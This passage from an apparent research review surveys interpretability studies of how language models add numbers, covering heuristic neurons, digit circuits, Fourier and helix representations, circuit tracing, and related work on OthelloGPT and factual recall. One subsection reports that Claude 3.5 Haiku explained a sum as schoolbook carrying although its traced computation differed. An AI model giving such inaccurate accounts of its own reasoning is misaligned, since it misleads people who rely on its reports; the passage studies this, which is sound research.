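Other evidence also suggests that a model can have much of the right answer available and still fail to give it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and chose the problems so that about half its answers were wrong. Probes on the later layers recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. The probes probably weren't doing the addition themselves, because the operands were already readable in layer 5, long before the sum was. Sun and colleagues think the probes pick up partial, noisy information about the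 result that the model doesn't fully use.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the heuristics develop during training, using saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In each earlier version, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt brought accuracy close to zero in every version, so the researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics later replaced. They also saw nothing like the grokking that Nanda's team observed in modular addition.

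However, Pythia is bad at arithmetic. Even at the end of training, it solves 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions. It solves 75% of the divisions, but half of those have the answer 0. A model that never becomes reliable may never get far enough for a better method to take over. Llama3-8B would be more informative, but the researchers chose Pythia because its intermediate versions are public.

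The researchers analysed only sums that each model gets right. This excludes few sums for Llama3-8B, which has an overall accuracy of 95%, but for Pythia (43%) and GPT-J (37%), the circuits describe only how the model handles the minority of sums it can do.

### Do heuristic neurons rule out an algorithm?

These experiments show that a small share of neurons accounts for most of the later layers' contribution to arithmetic, and that simple rules partly predict when each neuron matters. They do not establish that the model has no single algorithm, and there are several reasons to doubt that conclusion.

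An orderly procedure can look like a jumble when researchers examine one neuron at a time, as in the modular addition network that He and colleagues studied. Nanda's team tested its formula by replacing most neurons' activations with the values the formula predicted. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't test their rules this way. Their results show that the labelled neurons are necessary, but not that the rules are a sufficient description of what the neurons do.

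It's also unclear how many of the neurons help to work out the answer. Many rules are about the result, and a neuron late in the network could respond to "result between 150 and 180" because earlier layers have already found the result. It would then only be translating a finished answer into logits. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used probes to read the answer from Llama-3-8B's layers. The probes first succeeded more than half of the time at layer 19, and their accuracy peaked at 92% at layer 29. The answer seems to form gradually, as one would expect if many neurons contribute to it, but this also means that later neurons have a partial answer to work from.

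Whether Llama3-8B adds by an algorithm also depends on what counts as one. "Score every number by the rules it fits and output the highest-scoring one" is a procedure that covers every sum, and it closely resembles the abstract algorithm that McCracken's team proposed for modular addition. But a single formula generates all the rules in modular addition, while the rules listed for Llama3-8B involve ranges, remainders and digit patterns with no evident common source. That difference is real, but it may partly reflect how the researchers drew up the list.

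Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the rule types by eye and that a model may use categories people don't recognise. About 9% of the important neurons fit none of their rules. A separate question is whether single neurons are the right parts to label.

The model's mistakes don't settle the matter either, because a noisy version of an exact algorithm would also make mistakes. The evidence does count against the simplest alternative, in which the model carries out something like the schoolbook method exactly and the neurons have no specialised roles. It leaves open whether the rules have some larger organisation.

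### Digit-by-digit circuits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that language models have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer, even when the whole answer is a single token. "Modular" in the title refers to these separate groups, not to arithmetic in which numbers wrap around.

They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 both have the units digits 7 and 1. A neuron belongs to the units circuit if its activation is similar for sums with the same units digits and different for sums with other units digits. They then gave the model 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the activations of the units circuit with those from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

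The table shows how often the model switched to exactly the predicted answer in addition.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The results for subtraction ranged from 7.5% to 64%. These rates are far above chance, given how many three-digit numbers there are. The effect was also fairly specific. Swapping the hundreds circuit in Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the predicted answer from 0.2% to 46%, while the probability of answers in which other digits changed rose much less.

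The separation isn't clean, though. In the same model, each of the three swaps moved 25 to 30 points of probability to numbers that don't combine the digits of the two answers. Also, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the circuits, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed, so a swap changes a large part of what the layer does.

Baeumel and colleagues don't think their findings contradict the bag-of-heuristics account. They suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of digit circuits. A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be detecting a final 4 or 9, and a neuron that fires for results from 200 to 290 may be detecting the hundreds digit. Among the highest-scoring neurons, they found one for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

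They describe this check as small and preliminary, and it can't account for all the rules. Nikankin and colleagues include 7, 11 and 13 in their list of divisors, and say they dropped others because no neurons matched them. Remainders on division by these three numbers don't correspond to any single decimal digit, so some of the heuristics may have a decimal structure while others don't.

The digit circuits don't perform full schoolbook addition, because they don't carry. The main experiments used only sums without carries. In a further test, the researchers reran 347 + 231 with the units-digit activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. A circuit that handled the carry would change the answer from 578 to 582. Instead, the model mostly shifted towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The researchers suggest that a separate mechanism handles carrying, but they didn't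 identify it.

### Models that write one digit at a time

Nikankin and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to models that split numbers into single digits, since the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating the digits. Such models also have a different task, because when asked for 347 + 231 they have to produce only the first digit of 578 at first and can produce the other digits in later steps.

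Baeumel and colleagues found a matching difference in Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. When the model was generating the first digit, the hundreds circuit took up 70–90% of the neurons in the later layers. A tens circuit appeared in only a few layers, and there was no units circuit.

That creates a problem for carrying, because the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the operands. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, and the carried 1 raises the tens from 9 to 10, so the first digit of the answer is 4 instead of 3. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead. If the tens add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there always is. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, so under this proposal the model can't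 reliably produce the right first digit.

The researchers calculate that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma-7B and the 94.6% for Mistral-7B on prompts without a worked example. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time if the digits are evenly distributed. The match is therefore less exact than it looks, and Gemma does somewhat better than the rule.

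A more specific test supports the proposal better. The team made five sets of 100 sums with different kinds of carry, and the two models struggled with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens add up to 9. Probes also recovered the units digit with less than 24% accuracy while the models were producing the first digit.

One-digit lookahead is a heuristic, since it sometimes fails, but it is also a single compact procedure that applies to every sum. It would count as a task algorithm in this report's sense, though not a fully correct one. A model can therefore rely on a heuristic without having a bag of them. However, the evidence here comes from probes and error patterns, and doesn't show what individual neurons do.

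Transformers can learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned multiplication with a blank token before each digit of the answer. At these blanks, the model built an explicit representation of the incoming carry. The paper argues that this result is compatible with the findings about heuristics, because those concern large pretrained models whose training data never required systematic carrying.

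### Newer models and written-out reasoning

Later neuron-level work has largely stayed with the same family of models. Naganna and colleagues repeated the labelling on Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models, and also used word problems and Python code. In Llama-3-8B, 94–100% of the important neurons shared by all three formats got a heuristic label for addition, subtraction and multiplication. The replication is useful, but it uses the same rule list and threshold, and the researchers again selected the neurons using only prompts that the models answer correctly. Outside the Llama family, *The Validation Gap* (2025) reports that in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the correct result of a calculation is linearly readable only in the higher layers. That agrees with the probe results for Llama but doesn't test for rules.

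All of these models are small or old by the standards of 2026, and the neuron experiments examine a single pass through the network that has to produce the answer immediately. Current models often write out intermediate steps, so they can write down a carry and use it later instead of working out the whole sum at once. Such a model could follow the schoolbook method in its written steps while using a bag of heuristics to compute each one.

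Some evidence suggests that the individual steps resemble bare sums. Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B solve word problems by writing a chain of additions. Probes trained only on bare three-digit sums detected wrong steps in these chains with over 80% accuracy, so the model seems to represent results similarly in both settings. Different computations could still produce similar representations.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses ablation to study written-out mathematics. It identifies a compact set of features (learned directions in a model's activations, rather than individual neurons) that appear to matter for arithmetic. Removing them from a model trained with reinforcement learning cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of features related to formatting changed accuracy by less than one point.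 The arithmetic features therefore contribute to longer solutions, but removing them all at once can't show whether each one follows a narrow rule or is part of a common procedure.

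## Number geometry and traced features in the same additions

Nikankin and colleagues started from the firing patterns of single neurons and concluded that models add using a bag of heuristics. Two other teams started from the geometry of the models' number representations, and a third traced learned features from the operands through to the answer. Each team described differently how a pretrained model adds two small numbers, although their descriptions have a good deal in common.

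### Waves in the scores for each number

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it to add two numbers up to 260, using short questions such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". The fine-tuned model got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Their main results therefore describe a model fine-tuned for the task, unlike the models in the heuristics study.

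They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. Some outputs raised the logits of all numbers close to the answer, 108, while others raised the logits of numbers at regular intervals. For example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, and attention in layer 40 promoted numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

A Fourier transform rewrites any such pattern as a sum of waves, each with its own *period*, the distance from one peak to the next. Across the test set, the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Zhou and colleagues call these wave-like components *Fourier features*. Identifying an answer takes both long and short waves. A wave with a period of 520 changes so slowly that it is nearly the same at 107 and 108, while a wave with a period of 10 that peaks at 108 peaks just as high at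 98 and 118. Together, the long waves fix the approximate size and the short ones pick out the right number within that range.

To test whether the model uses these waves, the team filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They counted periods of about 10 or less as short. The table shows accuracy after each change.

| Filtered outputs | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP layers | 5.9% | 27.1% |
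| MLP layers only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Attention layers only | 99.1% | 78.4% |

With long waves removed from the MLP layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still get the last digit right. With short waves removed from the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. General damage to the model would probably not produce such different errors.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention layers mainly compute its remainder. The conclusion about attention is less secure, because attention heads also carry information about the operands to the final position. The filter may therefore have removed the last digits of 15 and 93 before a later calculation could use them.

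The short waves come from pretraining on ordinary text. When the team trained the same architecture on addition alone, from random starting values, it reached 94.4% accuracy, had no strong short waves, and made errors of at most 2. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, reached only 54% when trained the same way. When the team gave it the pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five training runs.

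There is less evidence on models without fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, four worked examples in the prompt and found peaks at the same periods. The models' wrong answers were usually off by a multiple of 10 (93% of the time for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2). But the filtering experiments cover only the fine-tuned model, and a missed carry into the tens column would also make an answer off by 10.

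The peaks themselves also don't show much about how a model adds. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), they appear in every kind of language model, but whether a simple classifier can read remainders from the representations depends on the training data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser. The paper also reports that models trained from scratch on sums with single-token answers can learn several different strategies.

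### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had not been fine-tuned on sums. Nikankin's team also studied two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the third, Llama3.1-8B, is a close relative of that team's main model. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

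GPT-J's activations for the numbers repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also drift steadily in one direction as the numbers grow. A path that goes round in circles while moving steadily forward is a *helix*, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket contains nine values, one for the straight line and two for each circle. The matrix C, fitted by linear regression, maps them into the model's much larger activation space. For the number 36, the first value is 36. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round, in the same place as 6 and 96. On the circle with period 100 it is a little over a third of the way round, and on the circle with period 2 it shares a point with the other even numbers. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because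 it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

A curve can fit a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it, so they tested the fit by activation patching. They ran a prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted value for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they tried the nine directions along which the real activations vary most, and a polynomial with the same number of terms. The table gives the rise at the best layer in GPT-J.

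| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation (7.21 / 8.34). It still beat the nine main directions when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and it had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. Removing the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation. But the helix did worse than the nine main directions in multiplication and division, so the model's representation of numbers must have structure that the helix leaves out.

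The account also covers only two-digit numbers. The steady drift in GPT-J's activations breaks off sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 300, so the two studies overlap less than you might expect from their shared models.

### From two helices to an answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27, adds in four steps:

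1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 use them to build helix(a + b).
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few heads, turn helix(a + b) into logits.

Several experiments support this division of labour. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these 20 heads mainly carry the operands, five late ones write the answer to the logits, and four have mixed roles. The MLPs in layers 14–18 affect the answer mostly through later layers, and helix(a + b) describes their outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 on, the MLPs have more direct influence on the logits.

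GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts when the researchers mean-ablated all but 4,587 neurons (about 1%). They then modeled the input to each of these remaining neurons as a sum of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. This is good evidence that the neurons respond periodically to the numbers. However, each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable values, so the neurons needn't share one compact formula like the one Nanda's team found for modular addition.

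The waves also explain GPT-J's most common mistakes. Suppose the answer to 36 + 59 depends on four waves of equal strength, each of which peaks at 95. Candidate answers then get these scores:

| Period | 95 | 94 | 90 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | −1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| **Total** | **4** | **1.1** | **−0.05** | **3.8** |

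The neighbouring number 94 is far behind, but 85 and 105 are very close. GPT-J's wrong answers are 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, these errors should be more frequent when the last digits of the operands add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference and concluded that the problem lies in reading out the answer.

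Step 3 is the weak point. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the middle layers turn two helices into a third. They suspect that the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock procedure in small networks, and they call its method the "Clock" algorithm, but they couldn't isolate that computation. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the name. Pizza networks also start from points on a circle and reach the right answer, so a circular representation and a correct answer don't show which procedure a model used. A helix for 95 might also appear at the final position whatever the method, because that is how the model represents 95. The experiments give much stronger evidence for which quantities the model works with than for the procedure that connects them.

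Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models at addition, fits the helix account least well. Its operands lie on a helix too, but helix(a + b) explains less of what happens at the final position than it does in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because Llama's MLPs are *gated*, meaning that each neuron multiplies two signals together. They think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm, which they did not investigate. Nikankin's team got its main results from a Llama model, so the best evidence for the two accounts comes from different kinds of network.

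### Tracing 36 + 59

In all of these studies, the researchers decided in advance what kind of pattern to look for. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic instead trained a second network to divide the model's computation into parts, then labelled the parts.

The second network is a *cross-layer transcoder*. It learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features, and about 235 were active on an average token.

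To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the features. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add back the transcoder's errors, so that the final output matches the original model's exactly. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. They draw these contributions as arrows in an *attribution graph*, discard the least influential parts, and group similar features by hand.

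For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths.

- **Approximate size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding such numbers. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The two results are enough to give the answer. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92, so the model answers 95. The estimate only has to be right to within 5, and a path of intermediate precision narrows the range further. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

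Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path *lookup table features*, since they work like entries in a memorised addition table. The model needs this intermediate layer of features for particular combinations because a feature that reads only the operands, a and b, can't respond to all the sums that equal 5 without also responding to some that equal 4 or 6. Before its threshold, such a feature's input is one amount that depends on a plus another that depends on b. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both sums in the first pair, both of their inputs are positive, so at least one input in the second pair must be positive too. The same argument applies to ordinary neurons, though not strictly to gated ones like Llama's.

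The team tested the graph by changing features in the real model, usually by setting a group of features to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger change than ablation. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the size features on the operands weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore largely separate, as the graph indicates.

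The same three stages (operand features, lookup features and sum features) connected to one another across all 10,000 two-digit sums. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the very last layers. Ameisen and colleagues write that, seen through the transcoder, the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program".

Some of these parts are also used outside arithmetic prompts. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements,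 where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. The lookup features are therefore more like building blocks than parts of a circuit for one kind of prompt.

### How the model explains its answer

Anthropic's researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the schoolbook method. The graph for the answer 95 in this longer conversation contained the same operand, lookup and sum features as before.

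The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But it leaves out the size path, and the carry it describes does not appear in the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to compute them separately, as training rewarded correct predictions. If so, the explanation need not match the computation.

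This is a single example, and the conclusion depends on the graph omitting nothing important. It is still a good reason not to rely on models' own explanations to determine how they add.

### Sums that require a carry

A model that outputs the whole answer as one token can add two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum's size with the sum's last digit. Models that write the answer one digit at a time also have to predict carries.

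In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, adds three 10-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the estimate is slightly noisy, a potential of 1.51 still rounds down to 1, but a potential of 0.98 could easily reach 1 and give a carry of 1 instead of 0.

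In the model's last layer, activations for the same column total but different carries form a continuous path, ordered by carry potential. Wrong answers occur mostly in the gaps between digits. Most of this evidence comes from probes and two-dimensional maps of the activations, so it shows more clearly how the model arranges the information than how it computes it.

The idea fits well with the errors that Baeumel's team explained by one-digit lookahead. With two operands, the hard case was a next column that adds up to 9, which puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1, right at the threshold. Both proposals therefore predict errors in the same cases, although in one the model ignores all but the next column and in the other it takes every column into account imprecisely.

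### Shared predictions and conflicts

For sums with single-token answers, the accounts broadly agree that the model estimates the size of the answer, separately works out its remainder or last digit, and combines the two in the logits. The range and modulo rules in the bag-of-heuristics account do these two jobs. None of the accounts includes the schoolbook procedure. They all predict that damage to the remainder should cause small errors, and that damage to the size estimate should leave the last digit right. Zhou and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and the interventions on 36 + 59 support the first.

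The GPT-2 XL and GPT-J studies disagree about which components compute the answer. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, removing short waves from the MLP layers lowered accuracy by less than two points, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders to attention. In GPT-J, MLPs appear to build the answer, short waves included, while most of the important heads only move the operands. The difference could come from the models, the fine-tuning, or the filter, which can't distinguish a head that computes a remainder from one that carries a digit. Anthropic's method can't resolve the disagreement, because it breaks down MLP layers into features but holds attention patterns fixed.

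The helix's waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, also don't obviously fit the neurons that Nikankin's team matched to remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13. Either these neurons contribute little, or the labels are partly accidental, or Llama has structure that the helix doesn't capture. Some of the important features that Ameisen and colleagues found respond to numbers that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and waves with a few fixed periods can't describe these either.

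The larger disagreement is over whether the model applies one operation or many. Rotation treats every pair of numbers alike, which would make it a task algorithm, while a lookup table has separate entries for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Both give the same last digit for every sum, so only the intermediate steps can distinguish them, and the helix account lacks those at step 3. Ameisen and colleagues see no deep contradiction and describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose. They add that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. Whether rules and waves are one mechanism described in different units of analysis is a separate question.

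The studies measured different things, so it is hard to compare how much each account leaves unexplained. Zhou and colleagues showed that the waves are necessary, but they used only a worked example to show that a handful of them is enough to identify the answer. In GPT-J, the fitted neurons lose about a quarter of the real neurons' performance, and the real neurons already fail on a fifth of the prompts. Haiku's transcoder has a reconstruction error of about 22% on the MLP outputs, and its predictions about the effects of an intervention get worse with each further layer. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but unremarkable features, such as those that detect a maths problem.

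*Close enough?* (2026) reports that Štefánik and colleagues later found similar wave-like number representations across model families, and could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer follows those waves. The waves are therefore not limited to GPT-J. But the link to accuracy doesn't establish that models use the waves to add, because a model that got the sum right by any method might also represent the answer more cleanly.

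## Heuristic rules in board games, factual recall and other tasks

Arithmetic could be an unusual case. Sums make up little of the text that language models learn from, and a model that has to output the whole answer at once has little opportunity to work through the schoolbook method step by step. Researchers have also studied whether networks rely on collections of narrow rules when they play a board game, answer factual questions, navigate streets or predict planetary orbits.

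### A board state inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT to predict the next move in Othello from the list of squares played so far. The training data included neither a board nor the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li's team removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

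The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, but linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction in the activations stands for black. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a vector to the activations also changed a disc's colour in the network's representation. The predicted moves then fitted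 the altered board with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

This suggests that the network computes the board and then finds the legal moves, though not always in that order. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this becomes more common towards the end. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions in these late positions, so the network probably uses both methods.

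A probe can also find a representation of the board that the network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network represents the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use this representation to choose moves.

### Many small rules on one board

Being able to read the board doesn't explain how the network computes it. A 2024 analysis concluded that OthelloGPT probably uses a bag of heuristics, but couldn't rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended that work.

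One neuron from the earlier analysis marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. In that case, the opponent's new disc at A4 has probably just captured a line that ends at D4. But the neuron doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result. The rule also applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

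Other neurons help to choose legal moves. The 2024 analysis treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and compared its activity with the 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. For 75.2% of these patterns, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 was an almost perfect detector, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.99. Ablating such a neuron lowered the probability of the move that its pattern makes legal by an average of only 1.5%, but barely affected other moves.

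Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the team replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Replacing them with their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy. The arithmetic neurons lacked this kind of test, which shows that the rules can stand in for the neurons they describe.

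Singh and colleagues also zeroed the neurons that the trees linked to one particular pattern. Outside the central squares, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of those where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons are therefore fairly specific to their pattern. In most cases, though, zeroing them did not lower the probability that far, and the team concludes that the network has other mechanisms that the trees miss.

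It is less clear that these local rules are an alternative to an algorithm. All 1,036 patterns fit one description, an unbroken line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. A short program could check every square and direction in turn, but a transformer with eight layers has to do most of these checks in parallel, so it would need many separate detectors even if it followed the rule exactly. It also can't update the board one move at a time because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game.

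The detectors for legal moves thus have an obvious common source in the rules of the game, unlike the ranges and remainders in Llama3-8B. But the A4 neuron suggests that the network learned at least some of the cases separately, and only approximately.

### Factual recall as a sum of contributions

Pretrained language models also combine partial evidence when they recall facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, gave Pythia-2.8b prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each attention head raised the logits of right and wrong answers, and split each head's contribution according to the words it came from. They found four mechanisms:

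- *Subject heads* read from "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- *Relation heads* read from "country of" and promote many countries, including Italy and Spain.
- *Mixed heads* read from both and do both jobs.
- The MLP layers at the final position also promote many countries.

The model answers "Italy" because both the subject and the relation promote it. The subject heads promote information about the subject even when it is irrelevant. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for example, one of them promotes "basketball". The relation heads largely ignore the subject, and activation patching on the most important ones didn't reduce performance on average.

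Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add up the results of two simpler tests. One part would add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another would add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" would always score 1.5. For 12, "true" scores 2, so the model answers "true". For 8 or 9, "true" scores only 1, so the model answers "false". Adding the two parts' scores gives the right answer for every number, although neither part could do the task alone.

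As with the arithmetic neurons, parts that also support wrong answers add up to the right one. However, the Colosseum's location cannot be calculated from its name, so any model has to store that fact. This makes narrow, memorised associations much less surprising here than in addition. The recall mechanism also has far fewer kinds of part than the arithmetic one. "Add what is associated with the subject to what fits the relation" is a compact procedure for every prompt of this form, so it could count as a task algorithm even though several mechanisms carry it out.

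Chughtai and colleagues conclude that models tend to solve tasks by adding up independent circuits, but their evidence is narrower than this general conclusion. Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

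### Testing a world model from the outside

Researchers can also test whether a network's outputs are consistent with one underlying world, without examining its parts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. All chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

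Legal next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned the map. Vafa's team illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore tested longer sequences in two ways. The *compression* test checked whether the model allowed the same onward directions after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The *distinction* test used routes that lead to different situations, and checked whether the model recognised the directions that are legal in only one of them. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

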